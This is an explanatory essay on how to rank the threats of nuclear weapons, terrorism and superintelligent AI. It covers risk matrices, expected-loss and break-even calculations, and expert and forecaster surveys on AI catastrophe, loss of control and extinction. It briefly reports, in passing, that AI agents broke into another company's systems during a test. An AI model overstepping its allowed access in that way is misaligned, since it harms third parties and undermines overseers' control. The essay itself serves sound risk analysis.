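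The United States spends far more on nuclear weapons than on stopping their spread. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernizing American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. The Energy Department's nonproliferation program, which secures dangerous material abroad and helps detect secret weapons work, gets about $2.5 billion a year. Supporters of the larger budget would say that some of it also counts as spending to reduce the nuclear threat, because deterring attack prevents nuclear war, but it does little to stop another country from wanting a bomb.

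### What the wars did to Iran's program

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, eight months after the twelve-day war of June 2025. Strikes that day killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf. Washington and Tehran reached a preliminary deal in June 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

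The deal gave the United States and Iran 60 days to formally end the war and settle the nuclear dispute, and that time was running out in mid-August, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that they were still negotiating in November.

Iran's ability to enrich uranium is much smaller than it was. The bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all but one of its declared enrichment plants, and the 2026 war hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started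 that morning. As of November 2026, they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's enriched uranium is the larger worry. Just before the 2025 war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. By the agency's rule of thumb, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it to about 90 percent, the level weapons normally use. Reaching 60 percent takes most of the work, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. The agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that a significant amount was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check. Iran's security chief has repeated that the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium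 Won't Leave Country*).

The wars have therefore reduced both Iran's nuclear capability and what outsiders know about it. They may also have changed Iran's intent. Khamenei had publicly declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam, though outsiders disagreed about how sincere he was. His successors have seen two wars in which not having a bomb failed to protect the country.

Earlier attacks on nuclear programs had mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger, secret weapons program. Syria does not seem to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Diplomacy has also held Iran back. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited it to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to less than 4 percent and required close inspections. Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. Restraining Iran's program has thus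 required continued effort.

### Who else might want a bomb?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no country has joined the list since North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Kennedy's forecast was about as wrong as the early ones for nanotechnology, but governments worked hard to prevent it from coming true. They negotiated the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, sent inspectors, and offered allies protection so they wouldn't need their own weapons. Some countries also lost interest. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as apartheid was ending.

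Interest in nuclear weapons now seems to be growing again. SIPRI describes debates in East Asia, Europe and the Middle East about giving nuclear weapons a larger role in defending countries that have none. Several European governments, including Germany's, want France and Britain to supplement the existing arrangement, under which the United States bases nuclear bombs on allied territory. That would not strictly be proliferation, because no new country would control a weapon.

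It is too early to say how much the 2026 war has added to this interest. Many of the debates SIPRI describes took place in 2025, and in Europe they were more about Russia and doubts about American protection. Governments could also draw opposite lessons from the war. Nobody has attacked North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons, while Iran, which had none, suffered two bombing campaigns in eight months. That seems to favor getting a bomb. But Iran's attackers said they were acting to stop it from getting one, so a country that starts a program now may invite an attack. Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee safety either, since India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles in May 2025.

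The U.S. Intelligence Community says more countries might seek nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction if their region becomes less secure, international norms weaken, they doubt their allies, or they have less fear of punishment. Several of these conditions are already visible. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. In South Korea, polls regularly find that about 70 percent of the public wants the country to have its own bomb. South Korea has the industry to build one, probably within a few years, and the main things stopping it are its alliance with the United States and the sanctions it would expect.

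## How can such different threats be compared?

Few security officials would accept a ranking of threats based on deaths in 2025. It would put terrorism, which killed thousands of people that year, far ahead of nuclear weapons, which killed nobody, and superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Analysts have several ways of combining a threat's likelihood with its potential harm, and these methods can produce different rankings from the same facts.

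### Scores on a grid

Britain compares threats using a risk matrix, a grid that scores each risk by likelihood and impact. The 2026 National Risk Register has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials judge impact across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, gets the top impact score of five and a likelihood score of four, which means a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years.

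A matrix is quick to read, and people from different departments can use it to argue about the same list. But each score covers a wide range, so two very different risks can land in the same box. Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose an impact score of four covers 100 to 1,000 deaths. One risk has a 4 percent chance of killing 900 people, and another has a 6 percent chance of killing 110. Both get the same impact score, but the second gets a higher likelihood score because the British matrix puts the boundary between three and four at 5 percent. The matrix therefore ranks the second risk higher, even though the first would cause 36 deaths on average and the second fewer than seven.

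Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when the more likely hazards are less severe. In those cases, they can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Terrorism and nuclear war fit that pattern, since small attacks are common and nuclear war is extremely rare.

The grid is less useful at its edges, where very different risks get the same score. The British impact scale is logarithmic, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains, so each step up multiplies the harm. This allows a flood and a catastrophe to fit on one chart, but the scale stops at five, so a disaster that killed 50,000 people in Britain would score the same as one that killed everybody. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2 percent, whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Much of the disagreement over superintelligence is about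 differences that the grid doesn't show.

American officials have sometimes handled scores even less carefully. The Department of Homeland Security often gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of one. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, point out that this could favor a target nobody would ever attack. A target scoring 80 and zero would rank above one scoring 55 and 20. Multiplying the two scores, as Singer did with capability and intent, would give the first target a zero.

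*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing scores with actual quantities, using ranges to express uncertainty. That is clearly better for dividing a budget. Rough scores may be good enough for the British register, which has the more modest job of helping hospitals, water companies and local officials prepare for emergencies, many of which would have similar consequences.

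AI is still not on the British risk grid. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told a parliamentary questioner, who had asked whether the next register would include a loss of control over AI, that all risks were under review and that AI already appeared as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2026 guide keeps AI in that category, though officials must also show how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies.

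### Expected loss

Expected loss avoids the problem of wide boxes by using the numbers themselves:

expected loss = probability × harm

If a threat could play out in several ways, the analyst calculates this for each one and adds the results.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Terrorism kills 50 people a year. Nuclear war has a 0.3 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million people. Superintelligence poses no risk for five years, then has a 0.5 percent chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth.

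| Threat | Expected deaths over one year | Expected deaths over ten years | Ten years, with the AI probability divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Nuclear war | 300,000 | 3 million | 3 million |
| Superintelligence | 0 | About 200 million | About 2 million |

Over one year, nuclear war ranks first and superintelligence last. Over ten years, superintelligence leads by a factor of more than sixty. It overtakes nuclear war about two weeks into the sixth year, so a government that plans five years ahead and one that plans six years ahead would rank the two threats in opposite order, even if they accepted the same forecasts.

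Dividing the AI probability by 100 puts nuclear war first again. The two threats would tie if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, once the risk began, were 0.0075 percent, or about 1 in 13,000. Two people who put that chance at 0.5 percent and 0.005 percent would both call a catastrophe unlikely in any given year, but they would rank the threats in opposite orders.

An expected loss is an average, so it can differ greatly from the actual loss. In this example, nuclear war kills an average of 300,000 people a year, but in any given year it kills either nobody or 100 million. There is about a 95 percent chance that neither catastrophe occurs in the ten years, in which case terrorism, with its 500 deaths, will have been the deadliest of the three. A government that ranked the threats correctly would therefore probably look foolish afterward, which makes the ranking hard to defend politically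 and almost impossible to check.

Counting deaths also leaves out most of the harm from cyberattacks. Analysts can instead convert all harm to dollars, and American regulators typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, the $10 billion of damage from NotPetya would count the same as 1,000 deaths, although the attack caused no confirmed deaths. A government that has to choose between protecting computers and protecting crowds is implicitly putting a dollar value on lives, even though some people will find such comparisons absurd.

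### Break-even analysis

Often nobody knows a probability well enough to calculate an expected loss. An analyst can instead work backward from the cost and ask how likely the threat would have to be for the spending to pay off. Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, did this for the increase in American homeland security spending after September 11. They started with this formula:

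benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even point:

attacks per year needed = yearly cost ÷ (losses per attack × reduction in risk)

Mueller and Stewart put the extra security spending at $75 billion a year, with $50 billion in federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from states and cities. They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent, leaving 5 percent. As a typical attack, they used the failed Times Square bombing of 2010, which they thought would have cost at most about $100 million had it worked.

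$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = about 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart deliberately chose assumptions that favored the spending. They left out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, private companies' security costs, and an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year among people who drove to avoid airport delays.

Their formula implies that the new spending would have to stop 750 attacks a year, because 750 attacks at $100 million each would cost $75 billion. They write that it would have to stop 1,667, but that headline figure is the number of attacks that would succeed each year without either the old measures or the new ones. The correction doesn't justify the spending, since 750 a year is still more than two a day.

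The size of the attack matters much more. By the same formula, the spending would break even at about 33 attacks a year like the 2005 London bombings, which cost no more than $5 billion. It would also break even at five attacks on the scale of September 11 every six years, at $200 billion each, or one nuclear bomb in Manhattan every 30 years, at $5 trillion.

One objection is that real terrorism is a mixture of all these. Suppose, very pessimistically, that without any security there would be ten small attacks and one London-sized attack every year, a September 11 every ten years and a nuclear bomb every 200 years. Losses would average $51 billion a year. Cutting them by 45 percent would save about $23 billion, or 31 cents for each dollar spent. The security would still cost about three times what it saved, and about half of the benefit would come from reducing the risk of a nuclear attack.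 Mueller and Stewart reasonably reply that anyone worried about the bomb should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism in particular. They say much the same about the danger that an attack provokes another expensive war, where the remedy is to avoid overreacting.

The objection that terrorism is rare because of security spending is harder to answer. Mueller and Stewart reply that a common threshold for unacceptable risk is a yearly death rate of 1 in 100,000. American deaths from terrorism would have to rise 35-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, to reach it. They argue that the plots exposed after 2001 would have killed far fewer people than that even if all of them had succeeded. But this leaves out any plots that security deterred people from starting. The low American death toll since 2011 fits their view, but it is a weak test because most of the security has stayed in place.

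Break-even analysis works for new technology too. A hypothetical program costing $1 billion a year that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 percent would pay for itself if the yearly risk were above about 1 in 34,000. This calculation values each life at $10 million and assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, or about 340 million people, without counting deaths elsewhere. Many people who doubt that superintelligence is a serious danger might accept that the risk is that high. They could still reasonably reject the program, because nobody knows how to show that it would reduce the risk by 1 percent, or at all.

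### Planning without probabilities

Terrorism risk has a market price, but no similar market exists for nuclear war or superintelligence. Mueller and Stewart report that in 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year, which implies a yearly chance of loss below 1 in 30,000. The premium was probably a little low because the government had promised to cover part of the largest losses.

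In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of six dangers to civilization over the next 30 years: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. The research organization RAND published the results in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which examines how each catastrophe could happen, how good the evidence is, whether the danger is growing and what might reduce it. The report considers four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. It includes harms other than deaths because an event that killed few people could still stop society from functioning.

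Willis and colleagues declined to rank the six threats by probability, and for most of them they gave no estimate of their own. They argued that the evidence was too thin and that the threats arise in such different ways that comparing their probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal." They did give estimates where there was a geological or astronomical record. A supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years, for example, and an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole planet hits about once in 10 million years. For nuclear war they only reported other people's estimates, which ranged from a negligible chance this century to more than 80 percent.

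They were more definite about consequences. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, but the chapter on nuclear war considers human extinction unlikely. If 50 bombs of roughly Hiroshima's size hit every city of at least 10 million people, the worst-case estimate is less than 165 million metric tons of soot in the upper atmosphere. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs put up at least 750 million. (The report's summary is less reassuring and leaves extinction open.)

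Willis and colleagues mostly saw AI as something that would make other catastrophes more likely. For example, a faulty AI system might give a president a false warning of incoming enemy missiles. They thought the dangers from AI and nuclear war would probably both grow over the next decade, but could not say by how much. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years, and called such scenarios thought exercises.

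That judgment quickly became dated. Since 2024, AI agents have broken into another company's systems during a test, which is far short of taking over the world but more than a thought exercise. The judgment was also easy to misread from the start. Willis and colleagues warned in a footnote that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability, but a busy official who reads that there is no compelling evidence of an AI takeover, and sees no number beside it, will probably treat the chance as close to zero.

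Willis and colleagues recommended choosing plans that work reasonably well across many possible futures, rather than ranking the threats. Planners would test each plan against a wide range of scenarios, look for the ones in which it fails, and change it as they learn more. This approach favors measures that help in several kinds of disaster, such as stronger local governments and better civil defense, over specialized ones such as deflecting an asteroid.

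This is sensible advice for a government that can't agree on the odds, but it favors preparing for disasters that leave survivors. Stocks of food and medicine would help after a nuclear war or a pandemic but would do little against a superintelligent system determined to get rid of people. Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because it was too unclear how a catastrophe might unfold. A planner who counted how many scenarios each measure helped in would therefore tend to spend little on the worst scenario.

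In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University (2026) suggests a way to put numbers on risks while showing how much is unknown. Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die with three visible faces, one showing a star and two blank. Only one face in six certainly has a star, so the evidence in favor of rolling a star supports just 1/6, which Lohn calls "belief". Two faces are certainly blank, so as many as four could have a star, which makes the "plausibility" 4/6. The gap between the two numbers is ignorance about the hidden faces, which a single estimate of 1/3, based on the visible faces, would not show.

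Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent may therefore mean very different things. One might have strong evidence on both sides, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe. The other might know almost nothing, with a belief of 0.1 percent and a plausibility of 99.7 percent. Their expected losses are the same, but research is worth much more to the second expert because it could completely change their estimate.

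Lohn admits that different rules for combining experts' answers can produce different and sometimes paradoxical results. The approach also doesn't determine how much to spend. An official who relied on plausibility could give superintelligence nearly the whole budget, while one who relied on belief would give it far less.

### What the next dollar buys

Even a perfect ranking of dangers would not determine how to divide a budget, because the largest danger may be the hardest to reduce. In the invented ten-year example, the same sum of money might cut the nuclear risk by 1 percent or the AI risk by 0.001 percent.

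- Nuclear war: 1 percent of 3 million is 30,000 expected lives saved.
- Superintelligence: 0.001 percent of 200 million is 2,000 expected lives saved.

In this example, the money should go to the smaller danger. The danger from superintelligence is about 67 times larger, but money spent on it is 1,000 times less effective. The answer would change if the money could cut the AI risk by more than 0.015 percent, and nobody can measure such effects that precisely. People who argue about whether AI or nuclear war is the larger danger often know more about the size of each danger than about how much spending would reduce it.

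How much others already spend also matters, because the best opportunities are usually funded first. In one rough model, each doubling of a budget removes the same share of the risk. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the expected loss times that share, divided by current spending. If two problems were equally large and equally easy to reduce, a dollar would do 100 times as much good in a field that gets $100 million a year as in one that gets $10 billion.

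This is the usual argument for working on neglected dangers, and it has two weaknesses. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows what to do about it. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, so more money for prevention would probably accomplish little at present. It's also easy to misjudge how neglected a problem is by counting the wrong spending. The huge American budget for nuclear forces makes work on nuclear danger look well funded, but very little of that money goes toward stopping proliferation.

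Lead time can change the order in which a government should act. In the invented example, superintelligence becomes dangerous after five years. If a defense would halve the risk but take eight years to build, a government that started now would have it for the last two of the ten years and save an expected 40 million lives. A government that waited for the danger to appear would save nobody within the ten years. But if the defense took only one year to build, the government could spend the next four years on nuclear risk, learn more about AI in the meantime and lose nothing by waiting.

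That assumes the government knows when the danger will begin. If superintelligence might arrive in two years or in twenty, waiting four years is risky. The government could compromise cheaply by starting the slow parts early, such as training specialists and doing basic research, and putting off the expensive parts that new information could make useless.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

Expected loss is known to work poorly as a measure when the possible harm is enormous. The 50 yearly deaths from terrorism in the example equal the expected deaths from a 1 in 160 million yearly chance of human extinction. For a speculative danger, nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 160 million from one a thousand times smaller. If officials ranked threats by expected loss alone, anyone could put a danger at the top of the list by imagining a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of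 this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens something so terrible that handing over your wallet seems worthwhile, however little you believe the threat.

Mueller and Stewart think this sort of reasoning distorted American counterterrorism. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "probability neglect" for dwelling on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. In 2001 a CIA analyst told Vice President Dick Cheney that al-Qaeda probably, but not certainly, had no nuclear weapon. Cheney answered that even a one percent chance had to be pursued "as if it were true". Treating a one percent chance as a certainty multiplies the estimated danger by 100, enough to reverse the ranking in the invented example.

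The simplest remedy is to ignore any danger whose chance of happening in a given year is below some limit, such as one in a million. But a limit is easy to get around, on purpose or by accident. An analyst could split a danger with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 into twenty scenarios, each below the limit, and the whole danger would drop off the list.

A limit would also exclude some well-supported risks. If an asteroid that hits once in 10 million years killed half of humanity, it would account for 400 expected deaths a year, eight times as many as terrorism in the example. That estimate should count because astronomers can track asteroids and geologists can date old craters. It would be better to discount speculative dangers for their lack of evidence than for their low probability. There is less reason to base decisions on a guess of one in a billion, especially since an equally small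 chance that the precautions cause a disaster could cancel it out.

Most people who worry about superintelligence say the risk is not tiny, and many published estimates put it at one percent or more. But the amount by which a particular program would reduce that risk can still be tiny. In the invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is about 2.5 percent. A program that removed 0.001 percent of that risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 4 million. An official who ignored any probability below one in a million would refuse to fund the program, even while fully accepting that the danger was real.

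That would probably be a mistake. The chance of dying on a short car trip is also well below one in a million, but people sensibly wear seat belts because they take thousands of trips. Governments likewise fund many programs. If their effects added up, a thousand programs like this one would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 4,000, which in the example would save 2 million expected lives.

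## How do experts, forecasters and the public rank them?

Surveyed experts usually rank war above AI for the next year or two. AI moves up when the question covers a decade or more, and it has tended to rank at or near the top when the question is about human extinction. Terrorism has nearly disappeared from recent expert surveys, partly because the organizers no longer list it separately.

### A million deaths or everybody

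In July 2008 people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
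| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Superintelligence comes last in the first column, behind nuclear terrorism. In the last column it ties with nanotechnology weapons for first place, and nuclear terrorism is less than a hundredth as likely as either. Superintelligence has the same figure for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that participants thought an AI that killed a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone, whereas they expected nuclear war to leave survivors in most cases.

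Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the numbers cautiously. They ignored blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. People who travel to a conference about global catastrophes also probably worry about them more than most. The participants rated nanotechnology weapons at least as dangerous as AI in every column, which looks odd given how nanotechnology has developed since.

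A more careful attempt followed in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. About half were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts. They worked in teams for four months, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median answers:

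| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

By 2100, the superforecasters thought, nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. These answers are consistent. They imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. (Dividing one median by another gives only a rough figure.)

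Which threat ranks first depends on how many people die in catastrophes short of extinction, and on whether future generations count. If such a catastrophe kills a billion people and extinction kills all 8 billion, the forecasts imply about 45 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2100 and about 48 million from AI. If the smaller catastrophes killed two billion each, nuclear weapons would lead. Also counting the people who would never be born after an extinction would put AI far ahead.

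The ranking also depends on the date. For 2030, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first even for extinction, at ten times the probability they gave AI. AI overtakes nuclear weapons in their forecasts somewhere between 2030 and 2050.

The AI specialists in the tournament were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. Their median forecasts were a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI. The nuclear specialists were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear extinction, which they put at 0.55 percent. Specialists may give higher numbers because they know more, or because people who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, even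 though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

Forecasting records so far don't settle whether experts or superforecasters are more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI progress.

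Nobody could check the forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Their success may reflect good judgment, or they may have already known their friends' opinions, since superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

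The tournament's forecasts are also old by the standards of AI, since they closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. If their estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen in the same proportion, AI would have passed nuclear weapons on that measure as well. Many forecasters now expect artificial general intelligence well before 2070, so the superforecasters might no longer rank nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

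The organizers asked both groups how they would allocate an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers, and both gave AI the largest share of each. The groups also divided $50 billion among the dangers in a hypothetical world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. They apparently thought that nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI risk was more underfunded.

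### One year, two years or ten

About 1,300 people answered the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) in August and September 2025. Some 38 percent worked in business, 24 percent in universities and 10 percent in government. They first picked the one risk they considered most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, then scored 33 risks from one to seven for likely severity over two years and over ten. The ranks below are out of 33.

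| Risk | Crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and tariffs | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| State-based armed conflict | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Cyber insecurity | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22 | 28 | 20 |

AI rises 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, more than any other risk, while armed conflict falls from fifth to twelfth. People can therefore cite the same survey for or against ranking AI above war, depending on which time horizon they use.

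The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as still distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI ranks low on the two-year list partly because the survey lists those risks separately. Someone who worries about AI-made propaganda could give a high score to "misinformation and disinformation", which came second on that list, and a low one to AI.

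AI's eighth place for 2026 is also weaker evidence of widespread concern than it looks. Only 4 percent of respondents picked it, which was enough because most of the 33 risks got 2 percent or less. A small, worried minority can raise a risk's rank much more when each respondent picks one risk than when everyone's scores are averaged.

Nuclear weapons rank low in all three columns, although few things on the list could do more harm. Respondents had to give a single score for "likely impact", so they presumably scored nuclear weapons low because they thought nobody would use them. The survey can't show how much each person lowered their score for that reason.

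Terrorism isn't on the list. The World Economic Forum ran a companion survey of more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies, in which "state-based armed conflict" covered terrorism along with civil wars and coups. Each executive picked the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Executives in Latvia, which borders Russia, chose armed conflict most often. Those in Germany most often chose AI, which the global experts had ranked 30th for the same period. The German executives were probably thinking more about jobs and competition than about superintelligence, since the question let them count any "adverse outcomes" of the technology.

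The Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* looks only twelve months ahead and leaves out most technological dangers. Stares (2025) explains that broad trends such as technological change are "simply too difficult to judge over a short time frame". In November 2025 the organizers sent a list of 30 possible conflicts to about 15,000 officials, academics and other foreign policy experts. About 620 replied, rating each conflict's likelihood and its impact on US interests.

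The top tier included worse fighting in Ukraine and Gaza, a crisis over Taiwan, clashes between Russia and NATO, and renewed war between Iran and Israel. It also included an AI-enabled cyberattack that badly disrupts American infrastructure, which respondents gave a roughly even chance of happening. The experts could not rank AI as a general trend, but they placed this specific event in the same tier as a confrontation with China.

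The rules for the list may also explain why it no longer includes a foreign terrorist attack on the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey* page notes that, as of the 2019 edition, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks on the country had consistently been top-tier concerns. The 2026 list mentions terrorism only in the lower tiers, in places such as Somalia and Nigeria, and puts domestic political violence in the top tier. The organizers chose the 30 conflicts from suggestions on social media, with help from the Council's own experts. The change shows that the organizers found other dangers more pressing, but the 620 respondents were not asked to rank an attack by al-Qaeda or ISIS on American soil.

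People can soon check the forecasts in a twelve-month survey. The experts gave a new war between Iran and Israel an even chance, and it began in February 2026. One event is weak evidence of good judgment, but nobody can check the World Economic Forum's ten-year ranking until 2036.

### Surveys that compare AI only with itself

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 national security practitioners responded. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

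Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent, but 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

They thought mass death much less likely. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many of them evidently think that people could lose control of an AI system without a catastrophe following. The phrase "outside human control" could cover a program that somebody shuts down the next day as well as a permanent takeover. On July 21, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, and some respondents might have said that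 this already counted as AI outside human control.

Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers about both the risk of an AI catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable. Many of the other 55 declined to name an acceptable level. Of the 56, 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample, although the foreword attributes this view to "a majority of respondents".

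The 61 percent also includes people whose two answers fell in the same range. Someone who thought the risk was 2 percent and would accept 4 percent could have chosen "one to five percent" both times, and would count as being at the limit. The firmer figure is the 45 percent, or about 25 people, whose estimate was in a higher range than their limit. It is striking that that many experienced officials and experts think the risk is higher than they would accept, but this falls far short of showing what their profession as a whole thinks.

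The sample probably leans toward people who see AI as an important issue, a possibility that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The organizers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. More than 93 percent of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55 percent listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. Funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI and has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The think tank behind the survey says its funders do not determine its conclusions. The choice of whom to invite seems a more serious problem than the funding, because 111 counterterrorism officers might have given quite different answers.

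The survey's list of top threats does not show whether AI outranks terrorism or war, because every item on it is about AI. Respondents chose their top three:

- 72 percent chose misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons.
- 51 percent chose automated disinformation.
- 39 percent chose security flaws in AI systems.
- 39 percent chose people gradually ceding their agency to AI.

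The survey's closest comparison of old and new dangers was a question about how AI would affect the risk of escalation between China and the United States. Only 7 percent expected AI to reduce that risk, while 54 percent expected AI to increase it, which is a reason to worry more about war between states.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The researchers replied in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into topics by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

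Karanam presents this as a corrective to media coverage of human extinction, and it is good evidence that most AI researchers don't have extinction foremost in mind. It is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who saw a 5 percent chance of extinction and was certain that AI would spread lies could reasonably answer "misinformation". The 3 percent figure for existential risk also depends on how the team categorized answers. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, 2 percent superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1 percent the loss of human agency. If nobody was counted twice, these and existential risk total about 10 percent, nearly the same share as malicious use.

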